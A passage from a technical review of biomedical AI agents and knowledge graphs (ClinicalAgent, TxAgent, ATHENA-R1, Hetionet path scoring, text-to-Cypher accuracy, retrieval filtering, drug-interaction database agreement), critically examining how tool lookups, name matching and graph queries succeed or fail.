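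Yue and colleagues put more weight on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a system ranks the cases it is looking for (the "positive" cases) above the rest. GPT-4 scored 0.46 and ClinicalAgent scored 0.79. The trained models scored higher, at about 0.87, but their scores can't be compared with ClinicalAgent's. ClinicalAgent's precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if 15 of the 40 trials were positive, while HAtten's are consistent only if 25 were. Either the two groups of methods were scored with opposite definitions of a positive case, or they were tested on different trials.

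None of the tests removed DrugBank and Hetionet while keeping the rest of the system, so the small gain over GPT-4 could have come from the databases, the tables of past trials, the enrollment model, the division into agents, or chance. ClinicalAgent is evidence that a model can call these databases, but not that calling them improves its answers.

### TxAgent and its 211 tools

*TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers treatment questions using 211 tools, collectively called ToolUniverse. The tools draw on drug labels from openFDA, on Open Targets (a platform linking drugs, diseases and the proteins that drugs act on), and on the Human Phenotype Ontology (a catalogue of disease symptoms). Most tools do one narrow job. For example, one fetches a drug's contraindications, and another lists the drugs whose labels name a given condition as a contraindication.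 TxAgent therefore gets its prescribing facts mainly from labels, not from DrugBank or Hetionet.

The descriptions of 211 tools are too long for the model's prompt, so a separate model called ToolRAG narrows them down. TxAgent writes a short description of the tool it needs. ToolRAG turns that text, and the description of every tool, into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then compares them by cosine similarity:

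similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *MedAI* (Cofala, Schrader and colleagues, 2025) reports that ToolRAG returns the ten highest-scoring tools and TxAgent chooses among them.

TxAgent works in a loop. At each step it writes its reasoning, makes one or more tool calls, and decides from the results whether it has enough information to answer. When a result is very long, the same model summarizes it and continues from the summary. This leaves room for more steps, but a summary could lose an important distinction, such as the one between "avoid" and "must not use".

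In one example, a patient who takes Prozac (fluoxetine) for depression wants to add Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disease called WHIM syndrome. TxAgent fetches Xolremdi's contraindications and finds that patients shouldn't combine it with drugs that depend on the liver enzyme CYP2D6 to be cleared from the body. The first lookup doesn't show whether Prozac is one of those drugs, so TxAgent also fetches Prozac's interactions and finds that CYP2D6 breaks it down. It concludes that the patient shouldn't take the two together.

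Lookups can also fail and need a second try. For a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, TxAgent found a suitable drug, Duvyzat, and called a tool that lists drugs by their use in children, but the tool returned nothing relevant. TxAgent then used ToolRAG to find alternatives and chose a tool that takes the drug's name as input. The result showed that Duvyzat was suitable for children over six.

The team trained TxAgent to do this on examples written by other programs. These programs generated 85,340 questions from drug labels and other databases. One copy of GPT-4o then solved each question with the tools, while another copy, which had the correct answer, gave it hints. Further checks removed solutions with wrong answers, faulty calls or database identifiers that the solver seemed to have invented. The remaining solutions contained 281,695 tool calls, and the team used them to train Llama-3.1-8B,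 a small open model from Meta. One weakness of this method is that TxAgent learned from searches guided by a model that had the correct answer, and it won't have that guidance when a doctor asks it a question.

### TxAgent's results

The main test, DrugPC, has 3,168 questions about drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, after the cutoff for Llama's training data. With multiple-choice answers, TxAgent scored 93.8% and GPT-4o without tools scored 76.4%. Gao and colleagues also ran the test that was missing for ClinicalAgent, replacing only the tools' results with ones that GPT-4o made up from memory. Accuracy fell to 72.7%, which is good evidence that the real lookups improve TxAgent's accuracy.

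But DrugPC's questions came from FDA labels, and so did most of the facts that TxAgent looked up. DrugPC therefore mainly tests whether an agent can find and read the right part of a label. It can't show whether the label is enough to answer a clinical question.

One question in a related test of treatment choices asks which of two drugs a 12-year-old boy with patchy hair loss should avoid. TxAgent chose the steroid triamcinolone because the label warns of hormone problems in children, and this choice matches the answer key. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model working from memory, answered that doctors commonly apply or inject this steroid locally for the condition and that little of it reaches the rest of the body. This answer counts as wrong on the test, though it is at least arguable. An agent that treats every label warning as a reason to avoid the drug would do well on questions like this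 one.

The team also changed how the questions refer to each drug.

| How the question identifies the drug | TxAgent's score |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 93.8% |
| Brand name | 93.6% |
| Generic name | 93.7% |
| Description only: correct answer | 90.4% |
| Description only: correct drug | 60.1% |
| Description only: correct drug and correct answer | 56.5% |

Switching between brand and generic names made almost no difference. TxAgent did much worse on the 626 questions that replace the drug's name with a description, such as what it treats and how it works, and identified the right drug 60.1% of the time. Gao and colleagues report in their abstract a variance below 0.01 across brand names, generic names and descriptions, but that figure comes from the first three rows of the table, which don't include descriptions.

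The gap between 90.4% and 56.5% is worrying because on about a third of the description questions, TxAgent gave the right answer after naming the wrong drug. Many drugs in a class share the same warnings, so a wrong record can easily contain the right fact. A test that scores only the final answer would count these cases as successes, as it would ClinicalAgent's Aggrenox prediction.

### What goes wrong when an agent has many tools

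CURE-Bench, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used TxAgent as its baseline. Cofala and colleagues entered an improved version and examined the tool calls. Some calls had the wrong parameter names, which made the agent repeat them. Sometimes TxAgent picked the wrong tool even though ToolRAG had offered a better one. Other calls ran but didn't return the expected information. The team doesn't report how often each problem occurred.

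ToolRAG, which had extra training on medical tool calls, did better than the other search methods tried in its place. General-purpose vector models came second. Keyword search did badly, since each tool's description is at most two sentences long and may not share any exact words with the request.

A new tool that fetches label text from DailyMed improved the entry further. TxAgent's openFDA tools return particular parts of a label, while the DailyMed tool returns a fuller account in one call. For intravenous ciprofloxacin, an agent using the openFDA tools might see only the contraindications section, whereas the DailyMed tool could also show it the boxed warning about myasthenia gravis. The drawback is a longer prompt with more irrelevant text.

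Xie and Zhang (2025), another prize-winning team, sorted TxAgent's 73 failures on 413 multiple-choice questions by cause in *CureAgent*. They attributed 48 to reasoning and retrieval, and in most of those TxAgent had found enough evidence but didn't base its answer on it. In another 14, the software couldn't read the final answer, and in 9 TxAgent ignored the formatting instructions. Better tool selection would therefore have fixed only a minority of these failures.

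Adding tools can make an agent less accurate. When Xie and Zhang moved TxAgent from a version of ToolUniverse with just over 200 tools to one with more than 600, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite within the original set, where accuracy on DrugPC rose from 78.4% with a tenth of the tools to 93.8% with all of them. Both results can be right, because TxAgent had been trained on the original tools and each one filled a gap in what it could look up. The later tools were new to it and may have made the right one harder to pick out. Xie and Zhang attribute the drop to the size of the collection, but their test can't separate the effect of size from that of unfamiliarity.

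A tool's name may also give a false idea of where its answer comes from. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tools.DrugInteractionAnalyzerAgent* describes a ToolUniverse tool, itself an AI agent, that takes a list of drugs and returns an analysis of their interactions. An agent that calls it to check ciprofloxacin with tizanidine gets an analysis generated by another model, and should look for a supporting label or database record before treating it as a recorded fact.

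### Results with newer models

Newer general models do well on CURE-Bench even without special training. On the competition's second test set, Xie and Zhang measured 69.3% for TxAgent, 71.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro without any lookups, and 81.3% for Gemini 3 Pro with web search. Their own entry scored 83.8%. It used three groups of ten TxAgents to do the lookups, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash to read each group's findings, search the web for anything missing and write the answers. This result fits their error count, since a model that is good at calling tools may still be poor at using the results.

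TxAgent's makers released a successor, ATHENA-R1, in June 2026. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained on the same kind of examples as TxAgent and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high score. The score depended on answering correctly, gathering evidence, and filling in tool inputs with values based on the question or earlier results. ATHENA-R1 has 212 tools and scored 94.7% on DrugPC with open-ended questions, compared with 92.1% for TxAgent.

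The team also tested it against OpenAI's GPT-5 on TreatmentPC, a set of 456 questions about choosing a drug for a particular patient.

| System | Tool use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No tools | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | Optional; used on 1% of questions | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | Required on every question | 70.2% |
| ATHENA-R1 | Used on every question | 82.9% |

The 2026 paper concludes that models are limited by their learned ability to reason over tool results, not by their access to tools. The row for required tool use supports this, because GPT-5 did no better with the lookups than from memory. The row for optional use is weaker evidence. GPT-5 called tools on only about five questions but answered 24 fewer correctly than it did without tools. So few calls can't explain that drop, so the cause must be the changed prompt, chance or both. Gemini's large gains from web search show that some models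 can use retrieved material well without special training.

ATHENA-R1's lead depends partly on the scoring. The systems wrote free-text answers, and GPT-5 matched each answer to one of the listed options. When ATHENA-R1 did this matching itself, its score dropped from 82.9% to 74.8%. The gap between ATHENA-R1 and other systems may also be different for models newer than GPT-5.

An agent with access to drug labels can still miss a contraindication. In one patient case, ATHENA-R1 was asked which beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart) would best suit a 51-year-old woman with severe asthma who had just had a heart attack. It ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways, then recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol. Carvedilol can also narrow the airways, and its US label contraindicates it in bronchial asthma. A lookup of carvedilol's contraindications should have shown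 this. Two of the three physicians who reviewed the answer gave it average scores above 4 out of 5, and the third gave it 2.17.

### Matching drug names

Once an agent has chosen a tool, it still has to find the right record. The most common problem is that a drug can have both brand and generic names. TxAgent's openFDA tools search for the name in both the brand-name and generic-name fields of the label, so "Prozac" and "fluoxetine" can lead to the same information. This probably helps explain why TxAgent's scores for brand and generic names are so close.

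An exact match on a brand name can return the wrong drug. Flomax in the United States is tamsulosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate, but in Italy the name has been used for morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory. An agent that searches an international list of products needs the country as well as the name.

Salts are a second difficulty. Manufacturers often combine a drug with another substance to make it more stable or easier to absorb, so a label may list "fluoxetine hydrochloride" where the doctor writes "fluoxetine". Software can usually drop the salt name safely. But penicillin G potassium can be injected into a vein, while penicillin G benzathine is only for injection into a muscle and has killed patients who received it intravenously. If the software reduces both names to "penicillin G", an agent could give the instructions for one when the doctor asked about the other.

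Combination products have the opposite problem, since one name stands for several drugs. To look up Aggrenox in Hetionet, an agent must first split it into aspirin and dipyridamole, because the graph's drug nodes are single compounds. Warnings about either ingredient generally apply to the combination too, but uses carry over less reliably. As a single-ingredient product, dipyridamole is approved in the US for preventing clots after heart-valve replacement, when taken with another anticlotting drug, but not for preventing strokes. An agent that looked up only dipyridamole could wrongly conclude that Aggrenox isn't a stroke drug. Searching for an ingredient can also bring up a combination by mistake, as happened when a search for tretinoin returned the label of a product that also contains clindamycin.

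It is more reliable to turn the name into an identifier first, and the skills.sh instructions begin this way. The agent converts the brand name to a generic name, then collects the drug's codes in DrugBank, in the chemical database ChEMBL and in RxNorm, the US National Library of Medicine's system of drug names. RxNorm has separate codes for ingredients, their salts and finished products, so an agent can record whether it is looking up aspirin or Aggrenox. It still has to pick the right code at the start, because every later lookup depends on it.

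### Matching diseases

Disease names are harder to match because they come at different levels of detail. The registry lists the Aggrenox trial under "cerebrovascular accident", which covers strokes from both blocked and burst blood vessels. But the entry rules reproduced in Decentrialz's *JASAP* required a cerebral infarction, which is a stroke from a blocked vessel, and excluded patients whose clot had come from the heart. ClinicalAgent had the entry rules, but its Hetionet function accepts only a disease name. If GPT-4 entered the registry's term, the lookup covered a broader group of patients than the trial did, including some whom a drug that prevents clotting could harm.

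TxAgent had a similar problem with a patient who had high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signals. It retrieved ten drugs for high blood pressure, then searched labels for drugs contraindicated in "AV block". Two of the ten came up in that search, and TxAgent offered the other eight as options.

That search term is too broad because it leaves out the degree of block, so it could rule out a drug over a type that the patient doesn't have. More seriously, it is also too narrow, because some labels use the term "heart block" instead. If the tool looks only for the words it receives, it will miss those labels, and the agent will treat the drugs as safe. An agent can reduce this risk by searching for several names, or by fetching and reading the contraindications of all ten drugs. The second method takes more calls but doesn't depend on guessing each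 label's wording.

### When the nearest name is the wrong drug

When a drug isn't in ClinicalAgent's table of past trials, the agent finds the closest name in the table and returns that drug's failure rate. Yue and colleagues present this as a way to make the system robust. It does help with spelling mistakes, but a drug that is missing from the table gets another drug's failure rate.

They don't specify how the software measures closeness. A common method is edit distance, the smallest number of letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer name gives a score:

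similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer name)

A doctor might ask about hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that isn't in the table. The table contains hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and cetirizine, another antihistamine, which the body produces when it breaks down hydroxyzine. Hydralazine differs from hydroxyzine by three letters out of eleven, a similarity of 73%. Changing hydroxyzine to cetirizine takes seven edits, a similarity of 36%. The software therefore picks hydralazine and returns its failure rate, which the agent reports as hydroxyzine's. The call has succeeded, the format is correct and the number looks plausible, so the result contains no sign of a mistake for the model or the doctor to notice.

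This may have affected the Aggrenox case. The safety agent reported the figure of 1.0 under the name "Aggrenox capsules", but the published example doesn't show whether the table had an entry for Aggrenox or the software substituted a similar name.

A minimum similarity score would stop some of these errors, but no single cutoff works. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, but their names are only 31% similar. A cutoff low enough to connect them would also accept hydralazine as a match for hydroxyzine. Software needs a list of synonyms to connect the first pair. To avoid confusing the second, it needs to require an exact match or ask the user. At the very least, the tool should return the matched record's name with the fact, so that the agent can compare that name with the one in the question.

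## How an agent finds and reads paths in a knowledge graph

When a graph has no direct edge between a drug and a disease, an agent can look for a path, which is a chain of edges leading from one to the other. Hetionet, for example, lacks a *treats* edge from the stop-smoking drug bupropion to nicotine dependence, but it does contain this path:

bupropion – *binds* – CHRNA3 – *associates* – nicotine dependence

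CHRNA3 is a gene for part of a receptor that nicotine acts on. The path records that bupropion attaches to this part of the receptor and that the gene has some link to nicotine dependence. It isn't evidence that bupropion treats the dependence, because a drug that made the craving worse could have the same path.

A metapath is the same chain with types in place of names, in this case compound–binds–gene–associates–disease. Researchers can use metapaths to test whether one kind of path is more common between drugs and the diseases they treat than between other drug–disease pairs, which is a much better test than checking whether some path exists.

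### Connections are easy to find

Hetionet's 11 node types form 66 pairs, counting each type paired with itself. Himmelstein and colleagues found that direct edges join 11 of these pairs, paths of two edges join 50, and paths of three edges join all 66.

These figures are about types, so they don't guarantee a path between every drug and every disease, but in practice there are many paths. The team's model for predicting new drug uses drew on 365 paths between bupropion and nicotine dependence, and on 392,956 paths for its top 100 epilepsy drugs, an average of nearly 4,000 per drug.

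Some of these paths are weak evidence on their own. One runs from bupropion to terminal insomnia (waking too early), then to varenicline, which has the same side effect and treats nicotine dependence. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that the shared side effect could point to a shared mechanism. It could also be a coincidence, since many drugs disturb sleep.

An agent that searches for any connection between a common drug and a common disease will usually find one. Language models are good at turning a chain of names into a fluent explanation, so a weak path can read like established pharmacology.

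### The degree-weighted path count

Some nodes have so many edges that a path through them means very little. For example, many drugs bind the liver enzymes that break them down, so a path through one of those enzymes could connect a large share of drugs to the same disease.

Himmelstein and colleagues corrected for this with the degree-weighted path count (DWPC). A node's degree is the number of edges of a given type that it has. Each path gets a score from the degrees along it:

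path score = (d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ)^(−w)

The DWPC is the sum of these scores over all paths of one metapath between the drug and the disease. The exponent w sets how much highly connected nodes lower a path's score, and w = 0 gives a plain count of paths. The Hetionet study used w = 0.4, which the team had chosen in earlier work.

The bupropion path has two edges, and each edge contributes a degree at both ends, so four numbers go into its score. Suppose that a drug binds 4 genes, 25 drugs bind the gene in the middle, that gene has links to 16 diseases, and the disease has links to 100 genes. The score is

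(4 × 25 × 16 × 100)^(−0.4) = 160,000^(−0.4) ≈ 0.008

Now suppose that no other drug binds the gene and that it has no link to any other disease:

(4 × 1 × 1 × 100)^(−0.4) = 400^(−0.4) ≈ 0.091

The second path counts about eleven times as much as the first, whereas a plain count would treat them as equal.

The same study includes an example of how badly edge counts can mislead. The team estimated how likely each drug was to treat each disease, using only the number of *treats* edges the drug and the disease each had. Methotrexate, a drug for cancer and arthritis, has 19 such edges, and hypertension has 68. From those counts alone, the team calculated a 79.6% chance that methotrexate treats hypertension.

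On treatments already in the graph, these count-based estimates had an AUROC of 97.9%. AUROC is the chance that a true treatment scores higher than a non-treatment, so guessing would give 50%. On DrugCentral indications that weren't in the graph, their AUROC fell to 54.1%. The full model, which used paths and gave every pair the same starting probability, reached 85.5% on those indications. So the paths contain information about treatment beyond what edge counts provide.

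The team compared each metapath's AUROC in the real graph with its AUROC in shuffled copies, where every node kept its number of edges but the edges were reconnected at random. The difference varied by metapath.

| What the path records | Gain over shuffled graphs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The drug shares a drug class with one that treats the disease | 23.3 |
| The drug has a similar structure to one that treats the disease | 22.8 |
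| The drug binds a gene associated with the disease | 14.5 |
| The drug shares a side effect with one that treats the disease | 14.0 |
| The drug lowers a gene that the disease raises | 1.7 |
| The drug raises a gene that the disease lowers | 1.1 |

The two strongest metapaths in this table go through a known treatment. In the epilepsy predictions, known treatments supplied 76% of the total support. A high score therefore often means that a drug is similar to ones doctors already use. This similarity is reasonable evidence, but it adds little to what is known about the disease.

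A drug can also rank high and still have a low predicted probability. The model ranked bupropion ninth out of 1,538 drugs for nicotine dependence, a good result for a treatment missing from its data. But bupropion's predicted probability was only about 0.9%, which is 2.5 times the average of 0.36%.

An agent loses all of this when it retrieves raw paths. ClinicalAgent's Hetionet function, for example, returns a path between a drug and a disease that contains only the names of entities and the verbs linking them. A path through a liver enzyme that many drugs bind looks just like one through a gene that a single drug binds. If the query asks for ten paths without sorting them, the database may return the first ten it finds. The model might discount the enzyme based on what it learned in training, but the lookup was supposed to make that unnecessary.

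A tool could instead calculate the score and return the best paths first. Hetionet's public website already lists the paths that contribute most to each prediction. These paths still need careful interpretation, because some may not reflect how a drug treats the disease. Cytochrome P450 enzymes, which mainly affect how the body clears drugs, supplied 5.6% of the support for the epilepsy predictions, more than any other target except the GABA-A receptor.

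### What the verbs leave out

The degree correction doesn't help when a verb is too vague. Besides the gap in *binds* described earlier, *associates* doesn't record whether a disease comes from too much or too little of a protein's activity. In the simplest case, a drug either raises or lowers that activity, so there are four combinations of drug and disease. Two help the patient and two do harm, but all four produce the same path.

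Epilepsy is a good disease for measuring this problem, because researchers can cheaply test in rodents whether a drug makes seizures more or less likely, and have done so for most approved drugs. Himmelstein and colleagues checked their top 100 predictions against the medical literature. They found that 77 of the drugs suppress seizures, 8 have no established effect, and the remaining 15, mentioned earlier, cause seizures. Nine of those 15 share a three-ring structure, and five of the nine are tricyclic antidepressants.

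The team replies that the list is still so strongly enriched for relevant drugs that working out the direction of each drug's effect is a logical next step. That is a fair reply for a project meant to suggest experiments, and almost all of the very highest predictions were drugs that suppress seizures.

The figure of 77 slightly overstates the method's performance, however, because the top 100 included 23 of the 25 epilepsy drugs that were already in the graph as treatments, and the model had learned from those edges. Of the other 77 drugs, 54 (70%) suppress seizures and 15 (19%) can cause them. These results are accurate enough to be useful in a laboratory, but not for an agent to recommend a drug to a patient with epilepsy. Some of the drugs that suppress seizures are also impractical. Isoflurane and desflurane, for example, are inhaled anaesthetics that doctors use against life-threatening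 seizures in patients who already have a breathing tube.

Recording the sign of an effect doesn't help much if the measurement behind it is weak. Hetionet separates drugs that raise a gene's activity from drugs that lower it, but those paths predicted little, as the last two rows of the table show. Direction is recorded even less often than sign, appearing only on the *regulates* edges between genes. These edges merge experiments that switched a gene off with experiments that overactivated it, so an agent can tell which gene affects the other, but not whether it raises or lowers the other's activity.

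Newer graphs that language models build from research papers have more precise verbs but can still lose meaning. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph built from 10 million abstracts, with 12 relations including "Treat", "Cause", "Inhibit" and "Stimulate". The graph's most common relation is still "Associate". When two abstracts give different relations for the same pair of entities, a model keeps one and discards the other. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause them, so a graph that follows this rule would lose either the benefit or the danger.

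Longer paths are also more likely to contain an error. Two experts checked a sample of the triples that Zhang and colleagues extracted, and each judged a little over 86% of the sample valid. If every edge had that chance of being right, independently of the others, a three-edge path would be entirely right about 64% of the time.

### Templates and model-written queries

Hetionet runs on Neo4j, a graph database that takes queries in a language called Cypher. Round brackets stand for nodes and square brackets for edges. This query asks which genes connect bupropion to nicotine dependence:

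```
MATCH (c:Compound {name: 'Bupropion'})-[:BINDS_CbG]-(g:Gene)
      -[:ASSOCIATES_DaG]-(d:Disease {name: 'nicotine dependence'})
RETURN g.name
```

With a fixed template, a programmer writes the query once and the agent only fills in the names. The query's structure stays correct, and the programmer can include conditions that a model might omit. For example, a multiple sclerosis query by Himmelstein and colleagues accepts a gene only if a genome-wide survey links it to the disease and the gene's partner is unusually active in a tissue that the disease affects. But a template works only for the kind of question the programmer had in mind.

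An agent that writes its own Cypher queries can run any query the graph supports, but it can also get the query wrong. *CypherBench* (2024) categorized the mistakes of GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B on graphs of general knowledge. Both models often reversed the direction of an edge, used a name that didn't match the intended entry, or wrote a pattern that was valid for the graph but didn't match the question.

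*Comprehensive Modeling and Question Answering of Cancer Clinical Practice Guidelines using LLMs* (Gupta, Ta and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 on a graph made from a lung-cancer guideline. Of the model's 59 queries, 39 (66%) had no error. Another 11 searched for text that didn't match the nodes, 5 allowed for paths of the wrong length, and 4 had faulty syntax. In one case the model searched for "resectable superior sulcus" in a single node, but the guideline has "resectable" and "superior sulcus" in separate nodes. Queries about staging alone were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% when the question added more specific conditions, as questions about real patients usually do.

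GPT-3.5 is very old now, and newer models do better, though not on every graph.

| Graph or test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-cancer guideline | GPT-3.5 | 66.1% |
| CypherBench, seven non-medical graphs | GPT-5.4 mini | 63.4% |
| CypherBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8% |
| Healthcare graph | GPT-5.5 | 95.1 (partial credit) |
| Healthcare graph | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.9 (partial credit) |
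| Hetionet | Qwen3.5-4B with extra training | 51.7 (partial credit) |

The last three rows come from *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both averaged about 78.5 across the paper's four benchmarks, so the healthcare graph was one of the easier ones. On Hetionet, the researchers tested only small models with extra training, and a second one scored 37.9. The large models might do much better on Hetionet, but these results can't confirm it.

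The CypherBench rows come from *CypherGuard* (Chen and Ozsoy, 2026). About 93.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's queries ran without an error message, but only 63.4% of all its queries gave the right result. So roughly 30% returned a wrong result with no error message to alert the model or the user. One query for the number of Germany's diplomatic partners returned double the true count, because the graph stores each relationship twice, once in each direction.

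Chen and Ozsoy then added a layer that checks and repairs the queries. It gives the model a list of common mistakes before the model starts, and corrects relation names and arrows that contradict the graph's structure. It then runs the query and, if the result is an error or empty, tries up to three repairs. With this layer, GPT-5.4 mini rose to 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 94.7%. The same method helped much less on a second set of 1,003 questions, raising GPT-5.4 mini from 47.4% to 56.3%.

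These repairs could be risky in medicine, because an empty result is sometimes the correct answer. When a query returns nothing, the software reverses all the arrows in the query and keeps the reversed version if it returns data. Hetionet has an edge recording that the gene HADH regulates STAT1, but none in the other direction. If an agent asked whether STAT1 regulates HADH, the correct result would be empty, but the repair would reverse the arrow and return the existing edge as a match.

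The published scores don't measure how often this would happen, because Cazzaro and colleagues removed questions whose reference query returns nothing, and Chen and Ozsoy did the same for their second set. This excludes one of the most important results a drug lookup can give, that the graph has no record of something. Removing these questions is still reasonable when building a benchmark, because an empty reference answer may be a mistake.

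An agent can also search a graph without writing queries. The method in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (2023) uses vectors, as TxAgent's tool search does, to find entries and facts whose text is close in meaning to the question. On 100 biomedical questions it retrieved the right context 97% of the time, compared with 75% for model-written Cypher. In a robustness test it stayed at 97%, while the Cypher method dropped to 0%, mainly because it needed the names in the question to match the graph's exactly. The vector method also used less than half as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Today's models would surely beat the 2023 Cypher figures, but a better model still can't match a name exactly if it has never seen the graph's spelling.

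When a name lookup fails, Chen and Ozsoy's repair layer takes the longest word of the name and lists up to three entries that contain it. For "penicillin G" that word is "penicillin", so the list could contain several different drugs. The model would have to choose between them, which carries the risks described earlier for penicillin salts.

### Cutting a large result down to size

A correct query can return far more results than a model can use. A single drug can have a long list of side effects, and searching two or three edges deep multiplies the number of results. Most systems therefore rank the results and put only the highest-ranked ones in the prompt.

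Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ReGraM*, describe one such method for PrimeKG. A model splits the question into up to three smaller ones, and software finds the medical terms in each. It collects the triples that involve those terms and picks 15, one at a time, by this score:

score = 0.7 × (similarity to the question) × (relation weight) − 0.3 × (highest similarity to a triple already picked)

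The relation weight runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and depends on the question's subject, so some relations get more weight in questions about drugs and others in questions about genes. The subtraction stops the software from filling all 15 places with near-duplicates.

Rewarding variety could remove an important fact. Suppose a patient has both epilepsy and myasthenia gravis, and the graph lists a drug as contraindicated in each. The two triples differ only in the disease, so once the software has picked the first, the second looks like a near-duplicate. In an invented example, the second has a similarity to the question of 0.6, a weight of 1.2 and an overlap of 0.9, so it scores 0.7 × 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.23. A less relevant triple with a similarity of 0.45, a weight of 1.0 and an overlap of 0.2 scores about 0.26 and is picked first. The order matters only when more than 15 triples compete,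 and splitting the question might also give each disease its own search. But the rule still lowers the scores of similar warnings, and a doctor may need all of them.

In *Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (2025), Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues instead discard paths with low confidence. A language model rates each edge when it builds the graph, and the software multiplies the ratings along a path. For example, three edges rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.50, which falls below a threshold of 0.6. The ratings describe how strongly two terms are related, so a high rating doesn't mean that the fact is true. Physicians who reviewed the graph found that it correctly linked diltiazem and nitroglycerin as heart treatments but left out contraindications for some patients. The team then added the missing contraindications.

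Neither method takes node degree into account. If two edges, each rated 0.95, connect through a liver enzyme with many connections, the path has a confidence of 0.90 and easily passes the cutoff, while the DWPC would rank the same path far down the list.

In tests with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues' method averaged 54.2% on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. KGARevion, an earlier system that checks a model's statements against the same graph, averaged 46.2%. With short written answers, Lee and colleagues' method averaged 36.0% and KGARevion 31.5%. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions, the method scored 8.8 points lower than KGARevion on written answers. Lee and colleagues think this happened because the graph has little information on those topics, so strict filtering left too little evidence.

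Once the tool drops lower-ranked records, the model's input is the same whether a fact ranked sixteenth or was never in the graph. A tool could lower this risk by reporting how many records it dropped, or by always keeping contraindications, whatever their score.

### Graph retrieval compared with plain text

An agent could also skip the graph and search ordinary text, such as drug labels or papers. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) compared the two approaches on novels and medical texts. On both, text retrieval did better on simple questions, where the answer is usually in a single passage and a graph adds related but unnecessary material. Graph retrieval did better when the answer required combining facts from distant passages.

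Text retrieval can also make answers worse. *MedJudgeRAG* (2026) tested two small models on two sets of medical exam questions. The models answered from memory, with retrieved documents added to the prompt, and with a method that organises the same documents as a graph and judges the evidence for each answer option.

| Model and test | Plain text against no retrieval | Graph method against plain text | Graph method against no retrieval |
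|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MedQA | −2.0 | +10.3 | +8.3 |
| Mistral, MedMCQA | −4.7 | +8.8 | +4.1 |
| Llama, MedQA | −10.8 | +17.1 | +6.3 |
| Llama, MedMCQA | −9.3 | +11.7 | +2.4 |

The figures are in percentage points and use the better of the graph method's two versions in each case. Most of the 17.1-point gain recovers what the model lost when it was given plain documents. The graph may not be the main cause of the improvement. The model wrote the graph out in one version but not in the other, and Llama did better on both tests without writing it out. Judging the evidence for each option separately may therefore matter more than the graph. Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less easily distracted by irrelevant documents.

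Graph methods also differ a lot from one another. *AtomicRAG* (2026) reports scoring several points higher on a medical question set than text retrieval with reranking (a second sorting of the results) and several other graph methods. Its graph stores small factual statements instead of bare triples, which might keep some of the detail that a verb like *binds* leaves out.

All three comparisons turn text into a graph, so they mostly measure whether reorganising the same material helps, not whether a curated graph such as Hetionet or PrimeKG works better than the drug labels. Studies of ready-made graphs usually don't compare them with text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that their graph improved the answers of five models on seven sets of medical questions, but they compared it only with no retrieval and with another graph.

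Text is probably the better choice for the question about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis, because the answer is in one section of the label and the wording ("avoid") matters. A graph is more useful for a question such as which approved drugs act on the same receptor as varenicline, because no single label answers it and a researcher can check each candidate before anyone takes the drug.

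## How far drug-interaction databases agree

Doctors often prescribe amlodipine, for high blood pressure, together with simvastatin, for cholesterol. An agent that checks this pair in three interaction databases could get three different answers. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm and colleagues, 2022) found that Stockley's rates the interaction mild, MediQ moderate and Drugs.com severe. DrugBank's 2014 release didn't list the interaction.

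This is fairly normal. When researchers compare interaction databases, they usually find most of the interactions in only one of them.

### Coverage, overlap and kappa

Coverage measures a source against a reference set of facts that experts accept as true:

coverage = reference facts in the source / all reference facts

Overlap measures sources against each other, so it needs no reference set:

overlap = interactions in every source / interactions in at least one source

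Some studies divide by the size of one source instead, which gives a higher figure.

Two sources can also agree by chance. Kappa, used earlier for the physicians who reviewed Hetionet's treatments, corrects for this, and Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more sources. Its observed agreement is the average across all pairs of sources, and its chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. Researchers often call a kappa of up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair and 0.41 to 0.60 moderate.

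### DrugBank against NDF-RT

In 2014, Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider needed a new data source for a public interaction checker because its existing source, NDF-RT (the US Department of Veterans Affairs' drug terminology), was about to drop its interaction data. They tested DrugBank as a replacement in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (2015).

After both lists were converted to standard ingredient names, DrugBank had 11,552 interactions and NDF-RT had 9,392. Only 2,801 were in both, which is 24% of DrugBank's list, 30% of NDF-RT's, and 15% of all the interactions in either.

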